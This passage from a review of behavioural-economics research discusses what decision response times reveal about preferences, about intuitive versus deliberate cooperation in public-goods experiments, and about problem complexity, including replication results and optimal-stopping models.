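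The prediction held in all three studies. A measure of closeness in value explained 51%, 50% and 61% of the variation in average response time between questions, or 54% on average. When they let the discount rate differ for small, medium and large rewards, the average rose to 70%. They also ran the analysis in reverse, estimating α from the response times. The results were fairly close to the estimates from choices:

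| Study | α from choices | α from response times |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.0094 | 0.0112 |
| Cognition | 0.0060 | 0.0043 |
| Web | 0.0050 | 0.0051 |

Chabris and colleagues report a correlation of 0.97 between the two columns, but they calculated it from three pairs of numbers. Separate estimates for the three reward sizes in each study give nine pairs, with a correlation of 0.82.

The 54% refers to differences between questions after averaging over everyone in a study. Averaging removes most of the variation between people and from one moment to the next, so the figure does not mean that strength of preference explains half of the variation in how long an individual takes. Chabris and colleagues had also dropped the first two questions, which people answered slowly while getting used to the task, removed the slowest 2% of answers relative to each person's average, and adjusted for people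 speeding up with practice.

They also assumed that everyone in a study had the same discount rate. An unusually impatient person finds different questions difficult than other people do, but this doesn't show in the averages. The experiment also doesn't rule out shortcuts. Someone can turn down $55 in 117 days because an extra dollar is obviously not worth the wait, without discounting anything.

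### Ranking people by how long they take

In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) ask whether response times can reveal individuals' preferences. They give the example of Anne and Bob, who both prefer $40 in two weeks to $25 today. Anne decides in 5 seconds and Bob in 10. Anne is probably the more patient, because her faster choice suggests she was further from indifference, the point at which a person likes both options equally.

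Konovalov and Krajbich tested this with a single choice. At Ohio State University, 61 participants began by choosing between nothing and a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent, since 12/7.5 = 1.6. People with stronger loss aversion should refuse the gamble, and the stronger it is, the faster they should refuse. Forty-four participants refused, and the faster ones tended to be more loss-averse, as measured over all 30 choices in the experiment (rank correlation 0.43). Among the 17 who accepted, the correlation was similar (0.41) but could more easily be due to chance (p = 0.1).

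A correlation of 0.43 is modest but useful. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, the faster of two refusers is the more loss-averse about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The choices alone can't show which refuser is more loss-averse, since all 44 chose the same thing.

They also used three data sets with more choices per person. In these, 39 people chose between gambles and sure amounts, 41 chose between money now and later, and 30 divided money between themselves and someone else. From each set, they took the few questions on which nearly everyone agreed and looked only at people who gave the popular answer. When they used all of these questions, median response time correlated with the preferences estimated from each person's full set of choices at between 0.50 and 0.84, in groups of 19 to 26 people.

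Konovalov and Krajbich then inferred preferences from response times alone. This takes at least two response times, because a single one cannot show which option someone prefers. If Bob answers faster when the delayed payment rises from $40 to $50, he was probably leaning towards waiting, and if Anne answers more slowly, she was probably leaning towards taking the money now. With many questions, a researcher can look for the point at which a person is slowest.

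Their most successful method used only the slowest tenth of each person's answers. For each of these questions, they calculated the preference that would make someone indifferent between the options, then averaged the results. For example, someone indifferent between $25 today and $40 in 20 days has a daily discount rate of (40/25 − 1)/20 = 0.03. The correlations with estimates from choices were 0.71 for patience, 0.64 for loss aversion, and 0.44 and 0.56 for two measures of dislike of inequality. Fitting the whole drift diffusion model to the response times gave lower correlations, from 0.36 to 0.57, when everyone shared the same boundary. When each person had a separate boundary, the estimates of patience were unusable for 16 of 39 people.

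Slow answers are more informative about the strength of a preference than quick ones. In the model with a = σ = 1, about 62% of choices with a drift of 2 (a strong preference) take less than 0.48, as do about 30% of choices with no drift (indifference), so a time that short is only about twice as likely under a strong preference. About 20% of choices with no drift take longer than 1.5, compared with 1.4% of choices with a drift of 2, so a time that long is about fourteen times as likely under indifference. This comparison assumes that everyone has the same boundary.

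If slow choices are close calls, people should reverse them more often. Participants in two of the experiments saw every problem twice. In the choices between gambles and sure amounts, the median response time was 2.36 seconds for choices that people later reversed and 1.4 seconds for those they repeated. In the choices between money now and money later, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The gap remained after Konovalov and Krajbich adjusted for the estimated difference in value between the options. The simple model does not predict this gap, because it implies that quick and slow choices are equally reliable once the drift is fixed. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the same problem can be harder for a person on one occasion than on another, or that some people started with a bias towards the option they usually prefer.

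These results come from choices that took one to three seconds on average, the kind the model suits best. *Age differences in diffusion model parameters*, a meta-analysis, lists among the model's assumptions that the task is fast, that the decision has a single stage and that the parameters stay constant while the person decides. Rubinstein's roulette problem, a slow task that many people seem to have tackled in stages, probably breaks all three. Mistakes on the roulette problem were also faster than correct choices. In the model, a mixture of easy and hard problems should produce slow mistakes, because most mistakes occur on the hard ones. For example, if half of the problems have a drift of 2 and half a drift of 0.5, correct choices take 0.67 units of time on average and mistakes take 0.90.

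### Long deliberation over small differences

If response times peak near indifference, people spend longest on the choices where a mistake costs them least. The formulas show how little they gain. Tossing a coin picks the better option half the time. Deliberation raises that probability by ½ tanh(av/σ²), so if the options differ in value by d, the average gain is (d/2) tanh(av/σ²). Dividing by the mean decision time and writing the drift as kd gives

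gain per second = kd²/(2a).

The gain per second of deliberation therefore rises with the square of the difference in value. With k = a = σ = 1 and values in dollars, deliberating over a 50-cent difference earns 12.5 cents per second. Deliberating over a $2 difference earns $2 per second, sixteen times as much, and the person also decides sooner.

Chabris and colleagues nevertheless think it is sensible to deliberate for longer when two options seem close, because further thought then has a good chance of changing the choice. It is unlikely to do so when one option already looks much worse. They are right about the likelihood, but the value of deliberating also depends on how much is gained by switching, which is very little when the options are nearly equal.

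In Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's model, a sensible person keeps thinking until another second of thought is no longer worthwhile. The benefit of that second is the difference in value between the options multiplied by the increase in the probability of choosing correctly. A smaller difference makes a mistake less serious, which is a reason to stop early, but it can also mean that further thought raises that probability by more, which is a reason to continue. Either effect can be larger, so slow choices near indifference do not by themselves show that people are wasting time.

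People also do not know in advance how close the options are. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a constant boundary is best for someone who knows the size of the difference in value but not which option is better. Someone who also has to learn the size should lower her boundary over time, because a long wait without a clear winner suggests that the options are close in value. She will still spend longer on many close choices, since it takes time to discover that they are close.

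Slow choices can be mistaken more often even when thinking helps, because hard problems take longer and produce more mistakes. This explains why, in Hausfeld and Resnjanskij's data, each extra second went with a 1.4-percentage-point lower chance of choosing the better lottery. When the analysis used only the differences in response time caused by the cost of time, an extra second raised that chance by 2.3 to 3.7 points. This estimate assumes that the cost affected choices only by making people faster. If it also made them concentrate harder, the true benefit of an extra second is probably larger.

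The best evidence of misallocation comes from experiments that interrupted people. Krajbich, Oud and Fehr (2014), in *Benefits of Neuroeconomic Modeling*, found that participants consistently spent time inefficiently when they were nearly indifferent between the options, and that a simple intervention made them better off. Oud and colleagues (2016), in *Irrational time allocation in decision-making*, gave participants incentives to save their time for higher-stakes problems. Participants did not respond to the incentives but allocated their time better when the experimenters cut them off for taking too long. This improvement is hard to explain if they were already lowering their decision boundaries optimally.

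Outside a laboratory, the harm from such delays depends on what people would otherwise do with the time. Spending a few extra seconds on two similar snacks does almost no harm, and someone who thinks about which she prefers may choose faster next week. A shopper who spends an afternoon on two nearly identical washing machines loses more, and a time limit might help her. The same limit could be expensive for someone who is slow because she is comparing two complicated pension plans, which may differ greatly in value even if the difference is hard to see.

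## The dispute over whether quick cooperation is intuitive

The best-known argument from response times to intuition concerns cooperation, and most of the evidence comes from the public-goods game. Four strangers each receive $4 and privately decide how much of it to put into a common fund. The experimenter doubles the fund and divides it equally among the four. If a player contributes g and the group as a whole contributes G, she ends up with

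4 − g + 0.5G dollars.

When everyone contributes everything, each player leaves with $8. If one player keeps her $4 while the others contribute theirs, she leaves with $10 and they leave with $6. Each dollar she contributes costs her 50 cents, whatever the others do, and gives each of them 50 cents. The players are anonymous and play only once, so a selfish player who understands the game contributes nothing, but many people contribute about half their money.

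In *Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (2012), David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported ten studies using games of this kind. They found that people who decided faster contributed more, and concluded that intuition favours cooperation while reflection favours self-interest. Their explanation, which became known as the social heuristics hypothesis, is that cooperation usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again and remember how others behaved. Cooperating becomes a habit, which people bring into the laboratory. Those who stop to think realise that it does not benefit them there.

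Rand, Greene and Nowak also tried to change how people decided, by setting time limits in some experiments and, in others, by prompting people beforehand to rely on intuition or reflection (priming). These experiments are separate evidence from the correlation between speed and generosity, and the two have been criticized on different grounds.

### Making selfishness fast or slow

Krajbich and colleagues challenged the correlation, arguing that an experimenter can make either selfish or generous choices look faster by changing the sums of money on offer. Suppose that someone takes 2 seconds over a clear choice and 4 seconds over a close one, whichever option she picks. She makes 70 choices between a selfish and a generous option. She clearly prefers the selfish option in 40 of them and slightly prefers it in 10, and she clearly prefers the generous option in 10 and slightly prefers it in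 10. Her selfish choices take 2.4 seconds on average and her generous choices take 3, even though she has no intuitive leaning towards selfishness. A different set of choices could make her generous choices faster.

The first data set came from a dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. In Zurich, 25 people each made 70 choices between a division that was better for themselves and one that was better for the receiver. Selfish choices took 2.82 seconds and generous ones 3.10, a statistically significant difference by the usual standard (p = 0.04). But people chose the selfish option 64% of the time. The more often a person chose it, the faster their selfish choices were relative to their generous ones (correlation 0.6), and people who chose each option about half the time showed almost no difference in speed.

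To control for strength of preference, Krajbich and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about the receiver's money. In their model a person values a division at

(1 − w) × own payoff + w × receiver's payoff,

where the weight w can differ depending on whether she is ahead of the receiver or behind. Take a choice between keeping 80 and giving 20, and keeping 70 and giving 50. For someone with a weight of 0.3, the selfish division is worth 62 and the generous one 64, so the choice is close. For someone with a weight of 0.1 they are worth 74 and 68, and the selfish choice should be quick. Once the analysis compared choices with the same difference in value, selfish and generous choices took about equally long (p = 0.38 for the remaining gap). The raw gap had appeared because the experiment contained more problems in which the selfish option was much better.

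This shows that a second process is not needed to explain the gap, but one could still exist. With 25 people, a small remaining difference could easily go undetected. The weights are also estimated from the same choices. An automatic pull towards keeping the money would make someone choose the selfish option more often, and the model would record part of that pull as a low weight on the receiver.

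The second data set shows how the choice of questions can create a gap in response times. In it, 41 people each made 216 choices between $25 now and a later payment of up to $54. They took the immediate money 53% of the time, and did so about as quickly as they chose the delayed payment (1.17 seconds against 1.23). Krajbich and colleagues then kept only the 140 questions in which a typical person would find the immediate $25 more attractive. In this subset, people took the immediate money 68% of the time, and those choices were significantly faster (1.15 seconds against 1.26). A researcher who had asked only these 140 questions might have concluded that impatience is intuitive. The gap again disappeared when the analysis accounted for the difference in value between the options, this time using each person's own discount rate (p = 0.81).

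The third study used the public-goods game again. Students in Zurich received 40 units each and made three decisions about how much to contribute. Each unit contributed returned 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9 units to each of the four players, depending on the decision, so it cost the contributor a net 0.7, 0.5 or 0.1 units. Rand, Greene and Nowak also used a return of 0.5. Krajbich and colleagues analysed the decisions of the 175 students, out of 204, who afterwards answered two questions about the game correctly.

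| Return to each player | Average contribution | Faster half | Slower half | Rank correlation between time and contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | 14% | 38% | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 43% | 53% | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 63% | 70% | 58% | −0.15 |

If cooperation were simply the faster response, the faster half should have contributed more in all three versions. It contributed more only when contributing was cheap (0.9), and the evidence for that difference is fairly weak (p = 0.03). When contributing was expensive (0.3), the faster half gave much less, and the evidence is strong. The difference at 0.5 could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

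The original finding also loosely fits this account. Participants in Rand, Greene and Nowak's data contributed slightly more than half on average, so contributing was the more popular choice and should have been faster. In Zurich they contributed slightly less than half. But the Zurich average did not differ reliably from half, nor the correlation from zero, so the comparison adds little evidence for the account.

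The faster half also responded more strongly to the returns. Its contributions rose from 14% to 70%, while the slower half's rose from 38% to 58%. People following a fixed habit of cooperating would not have adjusted this much. Most of the quick students seem to have noticed what a contribution cost and decided without difficulty.

### Quick mistakes that look generous

Some quick contributions may be errors. In the standard public-goods game, a selfish player's best contribution is zero, so she can only err by giving too much. If a fifth of an entirely selfish group chose at random, the group would contribute about 10% of its money and look mildly generous. If mistakes are also faster than other choices, generous choices will appear to be faster than selfish ones.

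Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund (2014), in *Error Prone Inference from Response Time*, designed games in which mistakes can go in either direction. Players in groups of four had $10 each and saw a table of payoffs. A player earned most for herself by contributing $3 in the "Low" game and $7 in the "High" game. In both games, the group earned most if everyone gave $9. In the Low game, contributing $5 costs the player 50 cents compared with giving $3 and brings each of the others 50 cents, so it may well be generous. In the High game, contributing $5 costs her 50 cents compared with giving $7 and also costs each of the others 50 cents, so neither a selfish nor a generous player has a reason to do it.

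Among 160 students in Pittsburgh who could take as long as they liked, those who took a minute longer gave on average $1.14 less in the Low game and $0.96 more in the High game. Fast players gave similar amounts in both games, while slow players gave amounts closer to the one that paid them best. Excluding people who gave exactly $3 or $7, average contributions were similar ($6.10 in the Low game and $6.47 in the High game), even though the incentives differed.

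When the students played ten more rounds, average contributions fell towards $3 in the Low game and rose towards $7 in the High game. This is consistent with many early deviations being mistakes, because generous players would have had no reason to raise their contributions in one game and lower them in the other.

The payoff tables were more complicated than the usual rules, which may have produced extra errors. Recalde and colleagues therefore ran a simpler version in which a private bonus made contributing everything best for both the player and the group. Fast players still gave less than slow ones. Mistakes explain this result much better than strength of preference does. If response times reflected strength of preference, fast players should have given more, because selfish and generous players should both find it easy to give everything.

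The fast players in Pittsburgh hardly responded to incentives, whereas those in Zurich responded more than anyone. A difference in how well people understood the game may explain this. The Zurich students made three similar decisions in a row, so they could see the return change, and the analysis excluded those who failed the questions about the game. The exclusion probably raised the share of fast players who knew what they wanted. In Pittsburgh, each student made the first decision from a single unfamiliar table, and a quick answer was more likely to come from someone who had not worked it out.

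### Conflict between wanting to give and wanting to keep

Rand himself soon moved away from inferring intuition directly from speed. In 2015 he, Anthony Evans and Kyle Dillon published *Fast but not intuitive, slow but not reflective*. They argued that response times in such games mostly reflect decision conflict, which is how strongly someone feels torn between helping the group and keeping the money.

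Decision conflict is close to what Krajbich and colleagues mean by a weak preference. In a public-goods game, someone who cares only about herself and someone who strongly wants to cooperate should both decide quickly, the first giving nothing and the second everything. People who feel both pulls should take longer and may give an amount in between. Response time would then rise and then fall as contributions increase. A straight line fitted to the data could slope either way, making generosity look faster than selfishness if most of the quick players give everything, and slower if most of them give nothing.

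Some dual-process theorists accept all this and still defend the theory. In *Rethinking fast and slow*, a commentary on Krajbich and colleagues' paper, Pennycook, Fugelsang and colleagues (2016) agree that reverse inference, which they call the labelling fallacy, is a mistake. They point out that leading dual-process theorists had already rejected it. In their view, Krajbich and colleagues refuted one version of the theory but wrote as though they had shown that response times can't be evidence for any version.

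Pennycook and colleagues prefer versions that use response times to study what makes people start deliberating. One of their examples is a set of probability problems. In one problem, a man named Paul belongs to a group in which 99.5% of the members are nurses, but his description makes him sound like a doctor. Most people go with the description. In an experiment by De Neys and Glumicic, people who did so took about five seconds longer when the numbers conflicted with the description than when the two agreed. This comparison holds the answer fixed and varies the conflict, so it does not depend on labelling either answer as intuitive.

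Pennycook and colleagues concede that a single-process model, such as the drift diffusion model, also predicts slower answers when conflict is greater. They think another pattern is harder for such a model to explain. When the group was less lopsided, with 700 people of one profession and 300 of the other, the extra time people took to follow the description shrank, but people who followed the numbers took about as long as before. On the dual-process account, those who follow the numbers spend most of their time overriding the stereotype, which is equally strong in both versions, while some of those who follow the description never notice the conflict, especially when the numbers are less extreme.

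This explanation is plausible, but part of it is that some people overlook the numbers, which could also happen if everyone decided by a single process. The reply gives researchers a good reason to keep using response times in experiments that vary conflict, but the claim that quick contributors to a public good are acting on intuition still relies on the labelling fallacy.

### What happens when people have to hurry

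Randomly assigning time limits avoids some of these difficulties, because people with strong preferences should then be equally common in the hurried and unhurried groups. Krajbich and colleagues state that their results do not address evidence from such experiments.

In Rand, Greene and Nowak's experiments, participants under time pressure had to decide within 10 seconds and the others had to wait at least 10. The hurried group gave more, but the analysis left out everyone who had broken the time rule, including about half of those under pressure. In *Intuition and cooperation reconsidered* (2013), Gustav Tinghög and colleagues reanalysed the data with everyone included and found no statistically significant difference in either of the two time-limit experiments. Rand, Greene and Nowak replied that the difference was significant when they combined the two experiments. Tinghög and colleagues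 also ran their own experiments and found no effect of time pressure.

Excluding people who miss a deadline can make time pressure appear to raise contributions when it has no effect. Suppose half of all participants are habitually quick and contribute 60% of their money, the other half are slow and contribute 40%, and hurrying changes nobody's contribution. Under time pressure, only the quick half meets the deadline, so those left in the analysis contribute 60%. In the group told to wait, almost everyone does, so the average is about 50%, and the deadline appears to raise contributions by about 10 percentage points.

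Twenty-one laboratories in 12 countries repeated one of the time-limit experiments with 3,596 participants (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017, *Registered Replication Report*). The laboratories registered their plans in advance, and Rand advised on the procedure. Only 34% of the hurried participants met the 10-second limit, while 92.5% of those told to wait did so.

| Difference in contributions, pressure minus delay | Original experiment | Replication |
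|---|---|---|
| Everyone included | 8.6 points | −0.37 points |
| Only those who kept to the time rule | 15.31 points | 10.37 points |

With all participants included, the replication's 95% confidence interval runs from −2.60 to 1.86 points. The original estimate of 8.6 points was very uncertain, with an interval from −1.84 to 19.

Results from the Copenhagen laboratory show how the exclusion works. Hurried participants there contributed 53.5% on average, compared with 61% in the delay group. Of the 107 hurried participants, the 42 who met the time limit contributed 73%, so the 65 who missed it contributed about 41%. With those 65 dropped, the hurried group went from contributing 7.5 percentage points less than the delay group to contributing about 13 points more.

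Including everyone also has a disadvantage, because it measures the effect of telling people to hurry, which may be smaller than the effect of actually hurrying if many ignore the instruction. But the instruction did make people faster. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, average times were between 11.5 and 15.3 seconds in the hurried group and between 22 and 34 seconds in the delay group.

If time pressure had raised contributions by 10.37 points among the 34% who met the limit and had no effect on anyone else, the overall difference would have been about 3.5 points, well outside the confidence interval. On the same assumption, the interval still allows an effect of up to about 5.5 points among those who met the limit. An effect of 10.37 points would fit the interval only if missing the deadline made people less cooperative than they would have been after a compulsory wait. Bouwmeester and colleagues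 consider this possible but see no evidence for it.

Supporters of the hypothesis had suggested that it would fail among people who had played such games before, since experience teaches them that cooperating in a laboratory does not pay. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure raised contributions even when the instructions presented the game as a competition, and cited earlier evidence that experience weakens the effect. In the replication, however, the difference was negative whether the analysis excluded experienced participants (−2.19 points) or those who misunderstood the game (−0.64 points).

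Hurrying can still change decisions, despite these results. When Recalde and colleagues ran their games with time limits, and made sure that everyone under pressure answered in time, the hurried players made more mistakes and responded less to incentives. Such mistakes would be hard to see in the replication, where the average contribution was about 61% in both groups. If some participants answered more or less at random, their contributions would have averaged about 50%, which is too close to 61% to shift the result much.

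### Averages over many experiments

In 2016 Rand published a meta-analysis combining 51 studies with 15,850 participants. The studies encouraged intuition or deliberation in several ways. In games where selfishness always pays best, participants encouraged to use intuition cooperated more overall, though the results varied greatly between studies. For time pressure alone, the effect was 4.3 percentage points among people who kept to the time rules and 1.3 points among all participants. Much of the apparent effect of time pressure therefore came from excluding people who broke the time rules.

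In a later review of meta-analyses and other work published between 2020 and 2026, D'Ecclesiis and colleagues describe mixed results that vary with the type of social behaviour, the incentives and the method of inducing intuition. They also report a 2020 study by Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Michele Garagnani, who gave participants incentives to respect the time limits and found no average effect on cooperation.

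An average effect of zero could conceal opposite effects in different people. In 2018 Fadong Chen and Ian Krajbich found that time pressure can strengthen people's existing leanings, which would make generous people more generous and selfish people more selfish. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani found suggestive evidence that the effect of pressure depends on people's social preferences. Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik question whether such differences are real in the title of their 2026 paper, *Intuitive prosociality: Heterogeneous treatment effects or false positive?* Researchers who compare enough subgroups will find some differences by chance.

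The replication illustrates the risk. Bouwmeester and colleagues tested whether the effect of pressure varied with 13 characteristics, such as age, gender and trust in others, once with all participants and once after all their exclusions. Two of the 26 confidence intervals excluded zero, one for knowing other people in the room and one for gender, but each did so in only one of the two analyses. One or two such results would be expected by chance alone.

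### Perspective taking and a single process

D'Ecclesiis and colleagues also looked for such differences between people. Their participants chose among three ways to divide 96 points, keeping 30, 27 or 24 for themselves. The less they kept, the more the others received and the more equal the others' shares were. Among people who scored high on perspective taking, longer response times went with less generous choices. Among low scorers, the estimated relationship was in the opposite direction but could easily be due to chance.

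The effects are small. Among high scorers, taking ten seconds longer was associated with choices 0.04 points less generous on a scale from 1 (least generous) to 3 (most generous). The most generous choice cost only €0.18, so the experiment provides little evidence about expensive generosity. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues preregistered their analysis of empathy and reflection-test scores but added response times later. They also timed only the final page, after participants had seen the options in the instructions and answered questions about them, so some may already have decided.

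Strength of preference could explain the result for perspective taking. People who readily imagine how a division affects others may like the equal one more and therefore choose it faster. But the same explanation should apply to empathic concern (sympathy for others), and there the pattern was reversed. The gap in generosity between people with high and low concern was larger among slow choices than among fast ones. When the analysis included both traits, neither pattern was statistically significant alone, although the difference between them was. Another experiment would need to confirm this difference before we could infer much from it about intuition.

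Forst and Glöckner (2026), in *Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, tested more directly whether intuition and deliberation are different processes. They asked 128 people to choose the better of two stocks 60 times. Four experts predicted whether each stock would do well, and participants could see how often each expert had been right before. Forst and Glöckner told 67 people to decide intuitively and as quickly as possible, and 61 to decide consciously and take their time. The deliberate group took 9.2 seconds on average and the intuitive group 5.6. Deliberation improved accuracy slightly, from 87% to 91%.

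If deliberation is a separate process, more people in the deliberate group should have worked through the predictions step by step. Forst and Glöckner compared three step-by-step strategies with a network model called parallel constraint satisfaction, in which favourable predictions strengthen a stock and unfavourable ones weaken it. As a stock gains strength, the experts who favour it also gain weight. These adjustments continue until the network settles, which happens quickly when most of the evidence favours one stock. Someone who added up every prediction in turn would need the same number of steps, and so about the same time, whatever the experts predicted.

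The network model best fit the combined data on choices, response times and confidence for 59% of participants. The mix of strategies did not differ significantly between the two groups, though with about 60 people in each, the study could have missed a moderate difference. But the network model predicted response times and confidence better in the deliberate group, and it should have predicted them worse if people there had switched to step-by-step reasoning. They seem to have used much the same process for longer and with more care.

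The model still left most of the variation in response times unexplained. Its predictions had an average correlation of only about 0.25 with a person's response times, although none of the step-by-step strategies did better. Nobody else could gain or lose from a participant's choice of stock, so the experiment also could not reveal an intuitive pull towards sharing, if people have one.

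## Why very easy and very hard problems can both be answered quickly

People may answer quickly when a problem is easy, but also when it is so hard that thinking about it isn't worth the effort. As Gonçalves (2024) explains in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, response times can therefore mislead economists who infer that problems that take longer are more complex. Nathaniel Wilcox linked decision times to complexity in a 1993 paper on lottery choice, and other economists have since done the same for loans and investment portfolios.

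People often do take longer on harder problems. Gonçalves notes that these earlier studies found this in their data rather than assuming it. A recent example is *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), which rates a pair of options as easy to compare when they differ a lot in value relative to how dissimilar they are. In choices between lotteries and between dated payments, this rating predicted people's errors, their uncertainty about their choices and their median response times. These three signs of difficulty went together here, but they need not on problems that people see little point in thinking about.

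### When further thought is not worth the cost

Gonçalves's argument is based on the theory of optimal stopping, which the statistician Abraham Wald helped develop in the 1940s. A person who is thinking gives up c per unit of time, in effort or in other things she could be doing. She should stop when further evidence is no longer worth what she gives up to get it.

Suppose a person has to say which of two savings products will earn more. She gets $1 for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one, and a minute of thought costs her the equivalent of $1. She starts with no idea, so a guess is worth 50 cents on average. As she reads the terms, she grows more confident in one of the products, and she stops when her confidence reaches some level p. If she judges the evidence correctly, p is also the probability that her answer is right.

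The best level depends on the signal-to-noise ratio r, which measures how much a unit of thinking time reveals about which option is better. It is low in complex problems. Let d be the gain from being right (here $1), and let ℓ = ln(p/(1 − p)), the log odds that she is right when she stops. In the symmetric case of Gonçalves's model, the best stopping point satisfies

r² = (c/2d)(e^ℓ − e^(−ℓ) + 2ℓ),

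and she takes on average

ℓ(2p − 1)/(2r²).

The right-hand side of the first equation increases with ℓ, so a higher signal-to-noise ratio makes it worthwhile to wait for more confidence. That requires more evidence, but the evidence also comes in faster, so the average time can rise or fall. The table shows three problems. Gonçalves's own cost parameter is c/(4d) in this case, or 1/4.

| Problem | Signal-to-noise ratio | Accuracy, adjusting | Average time, adjusting | Accuracy, fixed boundary | Average time, fixed boundary |
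|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1.01 | 62% | 0.060 min (3.6 s) | 70% | 10.1 s |
| Middling | 2.37 | 88% | 0.135 min (8.1 s) | 88% | 8.1 s |
| Very easy | 5.59 | 98% | 0.062 min (3.7 s) | 99% | 4.4 s |

On the very hard problem, she stops after 3.6 seconds, when she is only 62% sure. Those seconds cost her 6 cents and raise her expected winnings by 12 cents over guessing. Waiting until she was 88% sure would take about 45 seconds, which would cost 75 cents and raise her expected winnings by only 38 cents over guessing. On the very easy problem, she is 98% sure after 3.7 seconds and has almost nothing left to learn. She takes longest in between, about 8.2 seconds when the ratio is 2.2. As complexity increases, her average time rises and then falls, while her accuracy falls steadily.

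A researcher who saw only the times of 3.6 and 3.7 seconds would think the hardest and easiest problems equally simple. Gonçalves finds that the variance of the times also rises and then falls as problems get harder, so it does not tell the two apart either. Accuracy would reveal the difference, but only if the researcher knows the right answers.

The last two columns of the table describe someone who cannot tell how hard a problem is and always gathers the amount of evidence that is best for the problem of medium difficulty. Her response time keeps rising with complexity, as in the drift diffusion formulas with a fixed boundary. Gonçalves states explicitly in the 2026 version of the paper that the inverse U appears when people observe the complexity in advance and adjust to it. Observing complexity in advance is plausible for a contract with twenty pages of terms, which looks hard at a glance,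 but less so for two short contracts that turn out to differ in one obscure clause.

The inverse U does not depend on the exact form of the model. It requires only that response time increase with the total amount a person spends on information. She spends nothing if information is free, or if it is so expensive that she buys none. She spends something at costs in between, so her response time must rise and then fall as the cost increases. Gonçalves shows that response time has a single peak under the most common assumptions about the cost of information, although other assumptions could produce several peaks.

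Optimal stopping also implies that people should think for longer when more is at stake. If the prize in the example doubles to $2, the average time on the middling problem rises from 8.1 to 13.4 seconds and accuracy rises from 88% to 94%. In an experiment in *Attention and Social Learning* (2026), participants paid more for accuracy spent 12 more seconds on each task and were right 69% of the time instead of 63%. Ten extra seconds was associated with a 3.2-point rise in accuracy, so the extra time would account for roughly four of the six points. Participants may have gained the other two by concentrating harder.

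### Able people are not always faster

Response times are an ambiguous measure of ability for a similar reason. In an extension of Gonçalves's model, people also choose how hard to concentrate, and concentrating is easier for abler people. They therefore concentrate more and learn more per second, which raises their signal-to-noise ratio.

Suppose one participant is more able than another, and her ratio is about 2.35 times his on every problem. On an easy problem, her ratio might be 5.59 and his 2.37, and the table implies that she answers in 3.7 seconds and he takes 8.1. On a hard problem, where her ratio is 2.37 and his is 1.01, she takes 8.1 seconds and he gives up after 3.6. She is more accurate on both.

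Gonçalves compares this to an exam, where students who hand in their work early tend to have done either much better or much worse than their classmates. He also cites several psychological studies in which more able people were faster on easy items and slower on hard ones. This is a reason to be cautious about treating slow players as sophisticated, as some research on games does. It is also a reason to be cautious about averaging times over people of different abilities, because the average may have no single peak even if each person's time does.

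### Five tasks with right answers

In *Complex for Whom?*, Agranov, Schotter and Trevino (2026) looked for the inverse U in an online experiment with 976 participants. Two of its four treatments included five tasks with a correct answer. The easiest was a choice between two 50-50 lotteries, one paying $15 or $7 and the other paying $3 or $1. Two other tasks replaced lotteries with boxes of money. For example, one set had 50 boxes containing $20 and 50 containing $10, and participants who chose it received the average, $15. The alternative averaged $11.20.

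The remaining two tasks involved voting. A ball was red with probability 0.7 and blue with probability 0.3, and a participant voted on its colour together with two computers. Both computers voted red if the ball was red, and each voted blue half of the time if it was blue. The participant's vote decided the result only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so her best vote was always blue. In the easier version she knew that the computers had disagreed, while in the harder one she had to work out that only this case mattered.

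Participants had 60 seconds for each task and could change their answer at any point. Their pay depended on the answer selected at a randomly drawn second, so they had a reason to record a better answer as soon as they thought of it. Agranov and colleagues used the time of the last click as the response time. This is more precise than the usual measure, because someone who has decided gains nothing by waiting to click.

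Accuracy was highest for the lotteries and lowest for the harder voting task. Average response time did not rise steadily as accuracy fell, and Agranov and colleagues take this as support for Gonçalves. The evidence is limited because there were only five tasks. The tasks also differed in how much there was to read, which could affect response times regardless of difficulty.

The confidence ratings fit Gonçalves's explanation less well. Someone who gives up on a hopeless problem should know that her answer is probably wrong. Yet participants reported similar confidence on tasks with very different accuracy, and Agranov and colleagues suggest that people may not realise when they are wrong. In the harder voting task, a participant might notice that the ball is probably red, vote red and see nothing more to think about. She would answer quickly without having noticed the difficulty, whereas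 Gonçalves's model assumes that people give quick answers to hard problems because they recognise the difficulty.

Another part of the experiment supports the same conclusion. Participants had to revise a probability after seeing evidence that conflicted with what they were first told. Those who were both faster and more confident than the median gave answers about 3 percentage points further from the correct one than other participants did.

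In an online appendix, Agranov and colleagues also tested the prediction about ability. They classified the 21% of participants who solved all five tasks as high-ability. These people were faster than the others on the easy lottery choice and slower on the harder voting task, as Gonçalves predicts. But everyone in the high-ability group solved the voting task, while the other group included everyone who failed it. The slower times may therefore show only that the right answer takes longer to find than the wrong one. A separate measure of ability would make this a better test.

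### What one extra cent can reveal

Researchers who know the right answers can measure complexity by counting mistakes. They are most tempted to rely on response times when the right answer depends on each person's preferences, as in a choice between insurance plans. For these cases, Gonçalves proposes offering people a one-cent subsidy for choosing a particular option and observing how many more of them choose it. The subsidy can change choices in a complex problem because people are still unsure when they stop thinking, but in an easy problem they are nearly certain and will ignore it.

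Gonçalves proves that the effect of a small subsidy increases with complexity. In the savings example, where each product is equally likely to be the better one, his equations imply that a one-cent subsidy raises the share choosing the subsidised product from 50% to 51.9% on the very hard problem, 50.2% on the middling one and 50.02% on the very easy one. Response times are almost the same on the very hard and very easy problems, but the subsidy has about 90 times as much effect on the very hard one.

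By the usual standards, an experimenter would need about 11,000 choices with the subsidy and 11,000 without it to be reasonably sure of detecting a shift of 1.9 points. A five-cent subsidy would shift choices on the very hard problem by roughly nine points, and about 450 choices of each kind would be enough to detect that.

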